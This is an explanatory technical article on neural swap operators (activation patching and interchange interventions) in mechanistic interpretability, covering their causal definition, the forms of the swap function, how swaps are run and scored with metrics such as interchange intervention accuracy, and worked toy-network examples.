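# Neural swap operators: replacing a network's internal activations with those of another input to produce counterfactual outputs

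## What a neural swap is and where the idea comes from

In a neural swap, a researcher runs an artificial neural network on one input, the base input, and partway through overwrites some of its internal numbers, wholly or partly, with their values from a second input, the source input. The network then finishes the computation from the altered state. The output is counterfactual because it is what the network would produce if only that part of its state came from the source input. Swaps are a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, where most people know them as activation patching or interchange interventions.

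### Layers, positions and activations

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. A typical layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one internal place on a given input, and a neuron is a single entry of that vector. Someone running the network can record any activation. They can also pause the computation, replace an activation with different numbers and let the computation continue.

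Most work on swaps concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a patching tool for non-experts.) The model turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through its layers, so that it holds one vector for every layer and every token position. Each layer adds to the vector it receives. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector at position i after layer l as

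h_i^(l) = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l)

Here a is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and m is the contribution of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. The running sum at one position is called the residual stream. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, and in a model that predicts the next token, each head can use information only from the current position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the residual stream vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Normalising the logits gives the probabilities of the next token.

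This layout determines what a swap replaces and what it can affect. Overwriting the residual stream at layer 10 replaces everything the first ten layers contributed at that position, while overwriting the output of one attention head changes a single term of the sum. Either change can affect only later computations, at the same position or at later ones in the text.

### The question a swap answers

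When a language model reads the prompt "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry several facts at once: the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence is about a location. A swap aims to find which part of the internal state carries one of these facts in a form that the output uses. The choice of source input determines which fact is tested. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, while activations from "The Louvre is in" locate where it processes the landmark. If copying one activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the prediction from Rome towards Paris, then that activation carried information about the landmark and later layers used it.

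A swap tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from an activation, can only show that the information is there.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network in which a probe can decode a value from a neuron that has no effect on the output. The network takes three numbers i, j and k and has three neurons, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle neuron and does not use the other two. A probe on the first neuron recovers i + j without error, which might suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3 on the base, and 9, 15 and 6 on the source. Writing the source value 9 into the first neuron during the base run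 leaves the output at 6, while writing 15 into the middle neuron changes it to 15.

A different network could produce the same sums in two steps, by computing i + j at one place, holding k at another, and adding the two at the output. Its ordinary outputs would not distinguish it from the earlier network. Swapping the first place in this network gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which neither input yields by itself. Making the same exchange by hand in the two-step algorithm (an abstract swap) also gives 12. Researchers look for this kind of agreement when they claim that a network follows an algorithm.

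### The general definition

Write x_b for the base input and x_s for the source input, and h_b and h_s for the activations that they produce at the site, the place where the swap acts. A site can be a layer, a token position, an attention head, a group of neurons or a subspace of any of these. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, a method for finding suitable sites, gave a definition in their first version, of May 2026, that covers the whole range from activation patching to weighted and subspace swaps. The network N runs on the base input with the activation at the site set to a combination of the two:

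h ← Swap(h_b, h_s)

Swap is the swap function. It takes two vectors and returns one of the same length, which goes into the base run in place of h_b. The network then recomputes everything downstream, and this altered run is the swapped pass. In the notation of causal inference its output is

y_swap = N(x_b; do(h ← Swap(h_b, h_s)))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. A causal model gives every variable an equation that computes it from other variables. The expression do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving all the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that X equals x. People who took aspirin by choice probably had a headache, but people assigned to take it in an experiment may not have. In a neural network, the layers' computations are the equations, so "do" amounts to overwriting an activation.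 *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention this way, as replacing a variable's mechanism with a constant function. The constant can be any value, including zero or random noise, but in a swap it comes from a real run of the network on another input.

A later version of *PLOT* drops the swap function and writes the operation as do(s ← s(x_s)), which sets a site s to its source value. The two notations are equivalent for many purposes. In the later notation, the definition of the site determines what is exchanged. For example, if s stands for the coordinates of an activation within some subspace, setting s to its source value changes only those coordinates. In the earlier notation, the site is the full activation, and Swap determines what is exchanged. The earlier notation is also slightly more general because it covers swaps that move an activation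 only partway to its source value. Chang and colleagues use such partial swaps in the later version too, but introduce them separately, as weights and an overall strength.

### From mediation analysis to activation patching

The idea appeared in statistics before machine learning. Causal mediation analysis divides a cause's effect into a direct part and a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The indirect effect is the change in outcome when the treatment is withheld but the mediator is set to the value it would have had under the treatment.

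In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin plays in the medical example. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. After "The man said that", it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the nurse prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes on the man prompt, and recomputed the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities. This is a swap with the nurse prompt as base and the man prompt as source. They note that a network can run on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. On sentences where the model must work out whom a pronoun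 refers to, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of swapping all of them.

One precursor appears in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve and colleagues, 2018), which mixed two samples inside an image generator by taking the activations of some channels of a layer from one sample and those of the remaining channels from the other. The paper called the result a hybrid. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the wider practice of intervening on activations to 2017 and 2018, when researchers forced single neurons on or off or adjusted activations using a probe, neither of which required a second input.

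The term "interchange intervention" comes from a different line of work. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studies a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers suspected that the model worked out the relation between two words, such as "pugs" and "dogs", and then reversed it if the sentence contained "not". If so, swapping the vector that stored the word relation between two examples should flip the answer exactly when the examples differed in that relation. They tried every pair of examples at one location, about 7 million swaps, and found four groups of examples within which the network and this algorithm always agreed, the largest with 98 examples. By their estimate, random effects would have produced fewer than 10⁻⁸ groups of more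 than 20, so the agreement was unlikely to be due to chance. But it covered only a small part of the data, hence the "partially" in the title. A year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues connected the method to a formal theory of when one causal model is a simplified version of another, and called the two inputs "base" and "source".

By 2021, researchers were using the same operation for two purposes. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component. Interchange interventions test the stronger claim that a component plays the role of a particular variable in a hypothesised algorithm. This claim is stronger because a component can have a large effect without playing any such role.

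Meng and colleagues made the operation widely known in 2022 under a third name, causal tracing. They studied where GPT models recall facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their base was the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", rather than a different sentence. The noise was usually enough to make the model answer wrongly. They then restored one activation at a time from the clean run and looked for those that brought back the answer "Seattle".

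The terminology is still unsettled. The term "resample ablation" comes from experiments that knock out a component by replacing its value with zero, an average, noise, or the value from another input. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, credit the last option, which is resample ablation, to Chan and colleagues (2022) and consider it probably the most principled, because the network really produces the replacement activations. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as one technique and find little consensus on how to carry it out. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing" because some people use it only for the version with noise, and others for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. They also call the base the "destination".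 Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues proposed in the preprint of *Causal Abstraction* to use "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. In the journal version, they use "activation patch" for any intervention on a hidden vector and "interchange intervention" only when the values come from other inputs. When a paper mentions "activation patching", it therefore helps to check where the replacement values came from.

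### The forms of the swap function

The general definition does not specify the swap function. Early work replaced whole vectors, single neurons or single heads. Later work swapped activations along directions that combine several neurons because, as Mueller and colleagues explain, the features that people can interpret often do not line up with individual neurons. This makes the search much larger. A vector of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, which one could in principle list, but the directions in the same space form a continuum, so finding the right one takes an additional procedure, often a trained one.

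The main forms are below, where Δ = h_s − h_b is the difference between the two activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the same symbols for the whole-activation and subspace forms.

| Form | Swap(h_b, h_s) | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | h_s, or equally h_b + Δ | |
| Partial strength | h_b + λΔ | λ: the swap strength, 0 for no change and 1 for a full swap |
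| Subspace | h_b + PPᵀΔ | P: a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace |
| Mask | h_b + m ⊙ Δ | m: one number from 0 to 1 for each neuron; ⊙ multiplies entry by entry |
| Weighted sites | h_b + λ Σ_j w_j P_jP_jᵀΔ | w_j: the weight of the j-th subspace |
| Oblique | h_b + ABᵀΔ | B: directions along which to read the difference; A: directions along which to write it; BᵀA = I |
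| Sparse features | h_b + D(m ⊙ (f(h_s) − f(h_b))) | f: an encoder into a long, mostly zero list of features; D: the matrix that turns features back into activations |
| Alignment map | φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(h_b) + m ⊙ φ(h_s)) | φ: an invertible change of coordinates |

Distributed alignment search, the best-known way of learning a swap, trains the subspace in the third row. All eight forms return h_b when the source equals the base, so one can test the code by swapping an input with itself and checking that nothing changes. Each of the first six forms adds MΔ to the base activation for some fixed matrix M, so the change depends only on the difference between the two activations. In the last two rows, f and φ may be nonlinear, in which case the same difference can produce different changes for different base activations.

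## Running a swap and scoring its output

Running a swap takes three forward passes, that is, three runs of the network from input to output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, which presents a software library for such experiments, use "The capital of Spain is" as the base input and "The capital of Italy is" as the source input. The steps are:

1. In the source pass, run the network on the source input and save the activation at the site, h_s.
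2. In the base pass, run it on the base input and record the output for comparison.
3. In the swapped pass, run it on the base input again. At the site, write Swap(h_b, h_s) in place of h_b, then let the network recompute every later activation and the output.

In pseudocode, with N for the network:

```
y_s    ← N(x_s), saving saved ← h at the site        # source pass
y_b    ← N(x_b)                                      # base pass
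y_swap ← N(x_b), with h ← Swap(h, saved) at the site # swapped pass
effect ← score(y_swap) − score(y_b)
```

Libraries save and overwrite activations with hooks, small functions that run whenever the network reaches a given component. Recurrent networks apply the same component at every time step, so a simple hook would overwrite the activation at every step. In the library of Wu and colleagues, each hook counts the steps and acts only at the chosen one. The weights stay fixed throughout. Anyone running a swap also has to switch off randomness such as dropout, which disables random neurons during training, because otherwise the output could change between passes even without a swap.

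The compute needed depends mostly on the number of sites. One source pass can save the activations at every site, so testing K sites on one pair of inputs takes K + 2 passes. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues measured the effects of 48 neurons on 1,000 pairs, which takes 48,000 swapped passes and at most 2,000 ordinary ones. A swapped pass can also start at the site, since everything before it is the same as in the base pass. For large models, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest fast approximations such as attribution patching, which estimates the effects of many swaps from gradients.

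### Choosing pairs and matching their tokens

A swap can only locate a computation that the network performs. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend checking that a model does the task well on both the original and source inputs. GPT-2 small answered 6% of their four-way multiple-choice questions about colours correctly, so there was little relevant computation for a swap to locate. Gemma-2 2B answered all of them correctly. When Chang and colleagues used a larger set of such questions with Gemma, they still ran every pair without a swap first and kept only the pairs for which the model answered both inputs correctly.

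Swapping at a token position also requires a rule for matching positions in the source to positions in the base. "Spain" and "Italy" are both the fourth token of their prompts, so the rule can simply match identical positions. But many names and numbers differ in token length, which shifts the position of every token after them.

The easiest solution is to discard such pairs. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models use the parts of drug names, compared prompts with real and invented names and kept only the sets in which the names and the full prompts had matching token lengths. After a further filter for a measurable difference in the output, 168 sets remained. Another option is to match positions by their role in the sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes how earlier work on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave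 an apple to" picked out by hand a few tokens that occur in every version of the sentence, such as the two mentions of John and the last token. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide each sentence into regions, such as the subject, and copy the activation at the last token of a region to the last token of the same region in the base.

Longer prompts may require matching every token. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses prompts with fixed section headings and maps the positions between two headings by linear interpolation. If a section covers tokens 10 to 14 of the source and tokens 20 to 28 of the base, source token 12 maps to base token 24. This keeps activations within the right section, but the matched tokens may be different words. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) instead inserts padding tokens until each segment has the same length in both prompts.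 Padding alone can change the model's answer, so the study discards samples whose logit difference becomes too large after padding.

### Two checks on the code

If replacing an input's activations with its own changes the output, the code may be reading the wrong position, or dropout may still be on. Code that never writes to the network also passes this check, so a second check is needed in which the output should change. Replacing the activations at every position of a layer with those from a different source input should produce exactly the source's output.

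Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this as the complete-cut identity. They call a site a complete cut if it is one of the following:

- All positions of one layer, in a network whose layers each read only the layer before. The two inputs must have the same length, aligned positions and the same padding.
- The output of the last layer at the last position, which they call the readout.

The identity holds because the rest of the computation has no other access to the input. Write h_C(x) for the activations at the cut C on input x, and g for everything the network computes after the cut. Besides h_C(x), g uses the weights, the position indices and the attention mask, which determines which positions each position can read. Call these side inputs e(x), so that

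N(x) = g(h_C(x), e(x))

The weights are the same for every input. Under the conditions above, the position indices and the mask are the same for the two inputs as well, so e(x_b) = e(x_s). The swapped pass therefore computes

g(h_C(x_s), e(x_b)) = g(h_C(x_s), e(x_s)) = N(x_s)

which is the source's output. At the readout, only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain, and these use neither the positions nor the mask. The identity therefore holds there even when the inputs differ in length.

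The proof assumes a full replacement but nothing about what the layer represents. Apart from rounding errors, a failure means that some information from the base input is still reaching the output. For example, the code may have missed a position, or may be reusing attention values it stored at later layers during the base pass.

Swapping the activation at a single position in the middle of a network is usually only a partial cut. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's movie review example, the base and the source differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Swapping the layer-2 activation at one of these words moves the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer, because the activation at the other word still comes from the base. A partial cut has no guaranteed effect, and it can even move the answer further than replacing the whole input does.

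### A network that stores two digits

A small example shows why the second check says so little about how a network represents its input. Suppose that a network reads two digits a and b and outputs the number they spell, 10a + b. Its hidden layer has two neurons, which compute the sum and the difference of the digits:

h = (a + b, a − b)

The output layer multiplies the first neuron by 5.5 and the second by 4.5 and adds the results. This gives 5.5(a + b) + 4.5(a − b) = 10a + b, as required.

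Let the base be (1, 2) and the source (5, 3). The hidden layer then holds h_b = (3, −1) on the base and h_s = (8, 2) on the source. These are the results of swapping one or both neurons:

| Swap | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −1) | 12 |
| Both neurons | (8, 2) | 53 |
| Neuron 1 | (8, −1) | 39.5 |
| Neuron 2 | (3, 2) | 25.5 |

Swapping both neurons returns the source's output, 53, because every path from input to output passes through the hidden layer. Exchanging only the digit a would make the digits (5, 2), so the output should be 52. Exchanging only b should give 13. Neither single-neuron swap produces 52 or 13.

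This happens because each neuron mixes the digits. After a swap of neuron 1, the layer holds a sum of 8 and a difference of −1, which would require a = 3.5 and b = 4.5, so no pair of digits produces this state. The output layer still computes 10 × 3.5 + 4.5 = 39.5 from it. The swap raised both digits by 2.5, but someone who looked only at the size of the change in the output, from 12 to 39.5, might conclude that neuron 1 stores most of the digit a.

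The network represents a separately from b, but not in a single neuron. Swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1) produces the state (7, 3), which gives 52.

### Swaps at several sites

Sometimes the hypothesis involves several sites, for example that the model might store a fact across neighbouring layers. Swaps at these sites interact, because the network carries the effect of an early swap forward to the later sites.

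*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) describes how to swap activations at several layers, l₁ < l₂ < … < l_m. A single source pass, run without swaps, saves the activations s₁, …, s_m. The base run then goes through the layers in order. At l₁, it replaces the ordinary base activation b₁ with Swap(b₁, s₁). At l₂, the network computes b₂ from the altered state, and the run replaces it with Swap(b₂, s₂). The remaining layers are handled the same way.

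For full replacements, it makes no difference whether b₂ comes from the altered run or from a clean base run, because the swap discards it anyway. For partial swaps it does matter. Take a network that passes on a number u and then doubles it, v = 2u. On the base, u = 1 and v = 2, and on the source, u = 3 and v = 6. Suppose that we move both u and v halfway to their source values. There are at least three ways to do this:

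- Using the altered state as the reference, u becomes 2, so the network computes v = 4. Moving v halfway from 4 to 6 gives 5.
- Moving v halfway from its clean base value, 2, gives 4. This overwrites the effect of the first swap, so the result is the same as if only v had moved.
- Adding half of the clean difference, 2, to the altered v gives 4 + 2 = 6. This equals the full source value, even though both swaps were supposed to go only halfway.

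A description of a multi-site swap should therefore state which reference it uses. The forward-pass rule gives 5.

The order can matter at a single site too. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves that interventions setting variables to fixed values can be applied in any order if they share no variables. If they share a variable, it keeps the last value set. Whole-activation swaps from clean source passes set fixed values, so they follow this rule. Swaps of overlapping subspaces can depend on the order in a more complicated way. In the two-digit network, swapping neuron 1 and then the diagonal direction, both from the same source, gives the state (9.5, 0.5) and the output 54.5. The opposite order gives the state (8, 3) and the output 57.5. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) explains that the theory of causal abstraction handles such conflicts by making the rule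 for combining interventions part of the definition. In practice, swapping perpendicular subspaces is easiest because the order makes no difference.

Even when the order is clear, the combined effect of several swaps may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The effects do add up in the two-digit network because it is linear. Its two neurons have effects of 27.5 and 13.5, and swapping both produces the full change of 41. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample, a network that copies its input x into two neurons and multiplies them. With x = 1 as the base and x = 3 as the source, swapping either neuron raises the output from 1 to 3, an effect of 2. Swapping both raises it to 9, an effect of 8. Attention also multiplies activations, so effects in transformers can also fail to add up, and testing sites one at a time can miss their combined effect.

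### Swaps from several sources

The replacement values can also come from more than one source. If the base is (1, 2), a comes from (5, 3) and b comes from (7, 4), the output should be 54. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* requires the sites to be disjoint, so that no site receives two values.

Wu and colleagues give an example with GPT-2. The base is again "The capital of Spain is", and the sources are "The language of Spain is" and "The capital of Italy is". They copy the layer-3 activations at "language" and "Italy" from their respective sources into one base run. If the model combines the two, it should respond as if the prompt were "The language of Italy is". "Italian" is among its five most likely next tokens, which is suggestive, though a place in the top five is a weak test.

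They call this version parallel. In their serial version, the researcher first copies the activation at "language" into the run on "The capital of Italy is", then copies the resulting activation at the last token in layer 10 into the base run. "Italian" again appears in the top five. *Causal Abstraction* calls a swap like this, whose source activation comes from a run that already contains a swap, a recursive interchange intervention. The serial version also has a different hypothesis behind it, which is that the altered source run should have already computed the answer by layer 10, and the second swap moves that answer into the base run.

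### The abstract swap and interchange intervention accuracy

To judge whether a swapped output is right, one needs a target. The two-digit example had one because we knew what exchanging a should do. In general, the target comes from a hypothesised algorithm, written as a causal model C with a variable Z. The abstract swap runs C on the base input but sets Z to the value it takes on the source input:

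y_abs = C(x_b; do(Z ← Z(x_s)))

In the example, C is the formula 10a + b and Z is a, so y_abs = 10 × 5 + 2 = 52.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the share of pairs on which the neural swap and the abstract swap agree. For a set D of base and source pairs,

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[κ(y_swap) = y_abs]

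The function κ turns the network's output into an output of the algorithm, usually by taking the most likely answer. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. Ideally, D contains every ordered pair of inputs, since exchanging the base and the source gives a different test. This is impossible for language models, so researchers use a sample of pairs.

Geiger and colleagues show with a tiny network that perfect behaviour does not imply a perfect IIA. The network computes whether two inputs are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its neurons are

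h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four inputs right. The hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. Now take (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, and swap h₁. According to the hypothesis, both inputs are now true. But the neurons hold 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the network answers "false". Over all 16 ordered pairs and both neurons, the swaps agree in 26 of 32 cases, an IIA of 81.25%. The authors then trained the network on this kind of swap, and a single update to its weights raised the IIA to 100%.

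Researchers can also use the same swaps to compare several algorithms. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z. They asked whether a subspace of each layer could hold one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. With (2, 3, 4) as the base and (7, 1, 5) as the source, the output after the swap should be 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 if the subspace holds X, (7 + 1) + 4 = 12 if it holds X + Y, and 7 + 1 + 5 = 13 if it holds the full sum. For each hypothesis, they trained a subspace to match its targets and measured the IIA.

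The single numbers had a high IIA up to layer 4, and only the full sum had one at layer 11. Between those layers, the sum X + Y did better than the other two partial sums, but none of the three matched on all pairs. The full sum had a perfect IIA at every layer, even the early ones, where the model had not yet added anything. This is because the target under that hypothesis is always the source's output, and a swap at a complete cut returns the source's output in any network. The IIA of a hypothesis is informative only if some easier swap would fail.

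### Log odds and shares of the total effect

IIA counts each pair as a success or a failure, so it misses changes that are too small to alter the answer. A continuous score shows them. For two possible answers, researchers often use the log odds, which are simply the difference between two logits. Tanyel and Ayvaz write

z = o_s − o_b

where o_s is the logit of the source's answer and o_b that of the base's answer. For the Colosseum prompt as the base and the Louvre prompt as the source, z is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The total effect T is the change in z when the whole input changes from base to source:

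T = z(x_s) − z(x_b)

Dividing the effect of a swap by T gives its share of the total effect. For example, if z is −4 on the base and 6 on the source, then T = 10, so a swap that raises z to −1 has 30% of the total effect and one that raises it to 1 has 50%. If IIA measures only which of the two answers the model prefers, as in the experiments of Tanyel and Ayvaz, the first swap fails and the second succeeds, because the threshold is z = 0.

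Ratios become unstable when the total effect T is small. Suppose one pair has an effect of 5 and a total effect of 10, and another has an effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.1. The shares are 50% and 500%, which average 275%. Tanyel and Ayvaz divide the average effect by the average total effect, which gives 54% here. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) instead drops pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task.

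Two papers that report a "share recovered" may also use different scales. Mueller and colleagues evaluate circuits, which are sets of components and connections that are supposed to account for a behaviour. They define

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is a logit difference, "empty" means the model with every component ablated, and "full" means the intact model. Zero here is the output of a model with nothing left intact, whereas in the log-odds example it is the ordinary output on the base.

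A larger share of the total effect does not always mean a better match with the hypothesis. In the two-digit network, the total effect on the output is 53 − 12 = 41. Correctly swapping *a* changes the output by 40, or 98% of the total. Swapping both neurons produces 100% of the total effect, but it also changes *b*.

If the base's answer starts far ahead, any damage that makes the model's two answers more equal will also raise the log odds z. In the example with T = 10, a swap that destroyed all information about the landmark and brought z to 0 would score 40% of the total effect without carrying any information about the Louvre. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately. If the logit for "Rome" has fallen but the logit for "Paris" has not risen, the swap has mainly removed the old answer.

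Despite this weakness, they trust the logit difference more than the probability of the right answer. Each component adds to the residual stream and so adds more or less directly to the logits, whereas probabilities depend on the logits exponentially. By their account, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of metric can change what a study seems to locate. When Zhang and Nanda swapped MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject stood out more clearly from the others when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference.

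### Comparing whole output distributions

Log odds track two answers and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. If a swap makes the model continue in Italian, the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" may barely change. A divergence compares all next-token probabilities at once. For distributions p and q, two common choices are

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i) and TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and TV the total variation distance. Both are zero if the distributions are equal. The price of including every token, as Heimersheim and Nanda note for KL, is that the score also picks up many changes that have nothing to do with the question.

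The score also depends on what one compares the swapped output with. Suppose the model gives Rome, Paris and Madrid probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the base, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on the source. One swap produces the source's distribution exactly, and another produces 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both are at a total variation distance of 0.7 from the base, but their distances from the source are 0 and 0.7. The distance from the base measures how much the output changed. To see whether it changed as intended, one needs the distance from the source or from the target of the abstract swap. Chang and colleagues record how much each answer's probability rose or fell, and compare these changes with those that the abstract swap produces.

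### Pairs that change the variable and pairs that do not

The choice of test pairs can give a useless swap a good score. If the variable has the same value on both inputs, exchanging it should not change the output, so a swap that does nothing is always correct on such pairs.

Chang and colleagues divide their test pairs into two sets for each variable. The sensitivity set contains pairs in which the source changes the variable's value, and the invariance set contains pairs in which the value stays the same. A good swap has to do well on both. They point out that earlier work mixed the two, so a method that found nothing could still get a high average score if most pairs were invariant.

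For the two-digit network, we can calculate these scores exactly. Suppose that we draw all the digits at random from 0 to 9 and test the hypothesis that a swap exchanges a:

| Swap | IIA when a changes | IIA when a stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Both neurons | 10% | 10% |
| Neuron 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Correct exchange of a | 100% | 100% |

Swapping both neurons produces the target output only if b is the same on both inputs. The invariance set detects swaps that transfer too much, like this one, and the sensitivity set detects swaps that transfer too little. If nine out of ten test pairs left a unchanged, making no swap would give an overall IIA of 90%.

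Such imbalances can arise unintentionally. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues looked for the carries in a network that adds two 4-bit binary numbers. The first carry is 1 only if the last bits of both numbers are 1. A natural way to make a source is to flip one of the base's eight input bits. Only two of these flips can affect the first carry, and each does so only if the other number's last bit is 1. Over all inputs, 7 out of 8 such pairs leave the carry unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would score 87.5% on these pairs alone. Chang and colleagues therefore added 18 sources for each base, chosen to change particular carries, and gave the two sets equal weight in the final score.

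Splitting the pairs by the variable is not always enough, because a variable can change without affecting the output. In the network that checks whether two inputs are both true, the first input makes no difference when the second is false. Making no swap gives the right output in half of the cases where the exchanged input changes, and in 75% of all cases. The network's IIA is only slightly higher, at 81.25%, and its swaps are right in four of the eight cases where the exchange should change the output. For such tasks, the pairs on which the abstract swap changes the output are worth reporting separately.

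One can also choose the target output first and build the inputs around it. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) do this in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* to test whether a network that reads and repeats a sequence stores each position separately. They start from a target such as "b d a c" and pick positions at random, say the first and third. The base has random symbols at those positions ("X d Y c"), and the source has random symbols at the others ("b 4 a 1"). Swapping the first and third positions should then make the network output "b d a c", and they count a swap as correct only if the whole sequence matches. Doing nothing gives "X d Y c" and swapping the entire state gives "b 4 a 1", so neither passes unless the random choice picks none or all of the positions.

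## Swapping a whole activation

The simplest swap function discards the base activation and writes the source activation in its place:

Swap(h_b, h_s) = h_s

In most papers, "activation patching" means swapping a whole activation. Lincroft and colleagues use the base prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a language model completes with "Rome". They take the layer-20 residual stream vector at "Tower" from a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copy it into the base run at the same layer. The model then predicts "Paris". Applying the unembedding step directly to the copied vector ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, so the later layers still had to process the vector to produce the answer.

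A whole-activation swap has no parameters to train. Its result still depends on the site, which prompt is the base, and how the prompts differ.

### From layers to neurons

| Site | What the swap replaces | If the output changes as intended | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions of one layer | The entire state | Uninformative, since any network returns the source's output | The code probably has an error |
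| Residual stream at one position | Everything the position has received so far | The position carries the difference between the prompts, and later layers use it | The difference has not arrived yet, has already moved on, or is also present elsewhere |
| Attention or MLP output at one position | What one layer adds | This layer contributes to the difference | Other layers may contribute the same information |
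| One attention head | What one head brings in from other positions | This head moves relevant information | Another head may do the same |
| Group of neurons | Part of what an MLP computes | These neurons help to compute or pass on the difference | The computation may be spread over other neurons |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and moving to smaller sites later. Swapping the residual stream at one layer and position at a time maps where a piece of information is. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda gives an example from indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". His base is the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to", so the answer is "John". In the early layers of GPT-2 small, swapping at the second mention of the giver, the one word that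 differs, restores the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last token.

The map shows how information about the giver travels, but not what the model does with it. As Nanda points out, the model might detect the repeated name early and pass on the result, or pass on the name and detect the repetition later, either of which would produce the same map.

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, swapped the last token's vector one layer at a time. Each prompt contains a few solved examples and a new one, and the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The labels are "true" and "false" in the source and arbitrary words in the base, such as "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The researchers suspected that the model first works out the answer, then translates it into the label words. If the source's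 answer is "true" and the base's is "dog", a swap between these two steps should produce "cat", which neither prompt yields by itself.

In Gemma-7B, swaps at layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer at "dog". At layers 18 to 20, the output was the predicted word in at least 70% of cases for nearly all the label words tested. At later layers, the output was increasingly "true". A test that recorded only whether the output changed would have counted these late layers as successes too, although swapping there just copies the source's finished answer.

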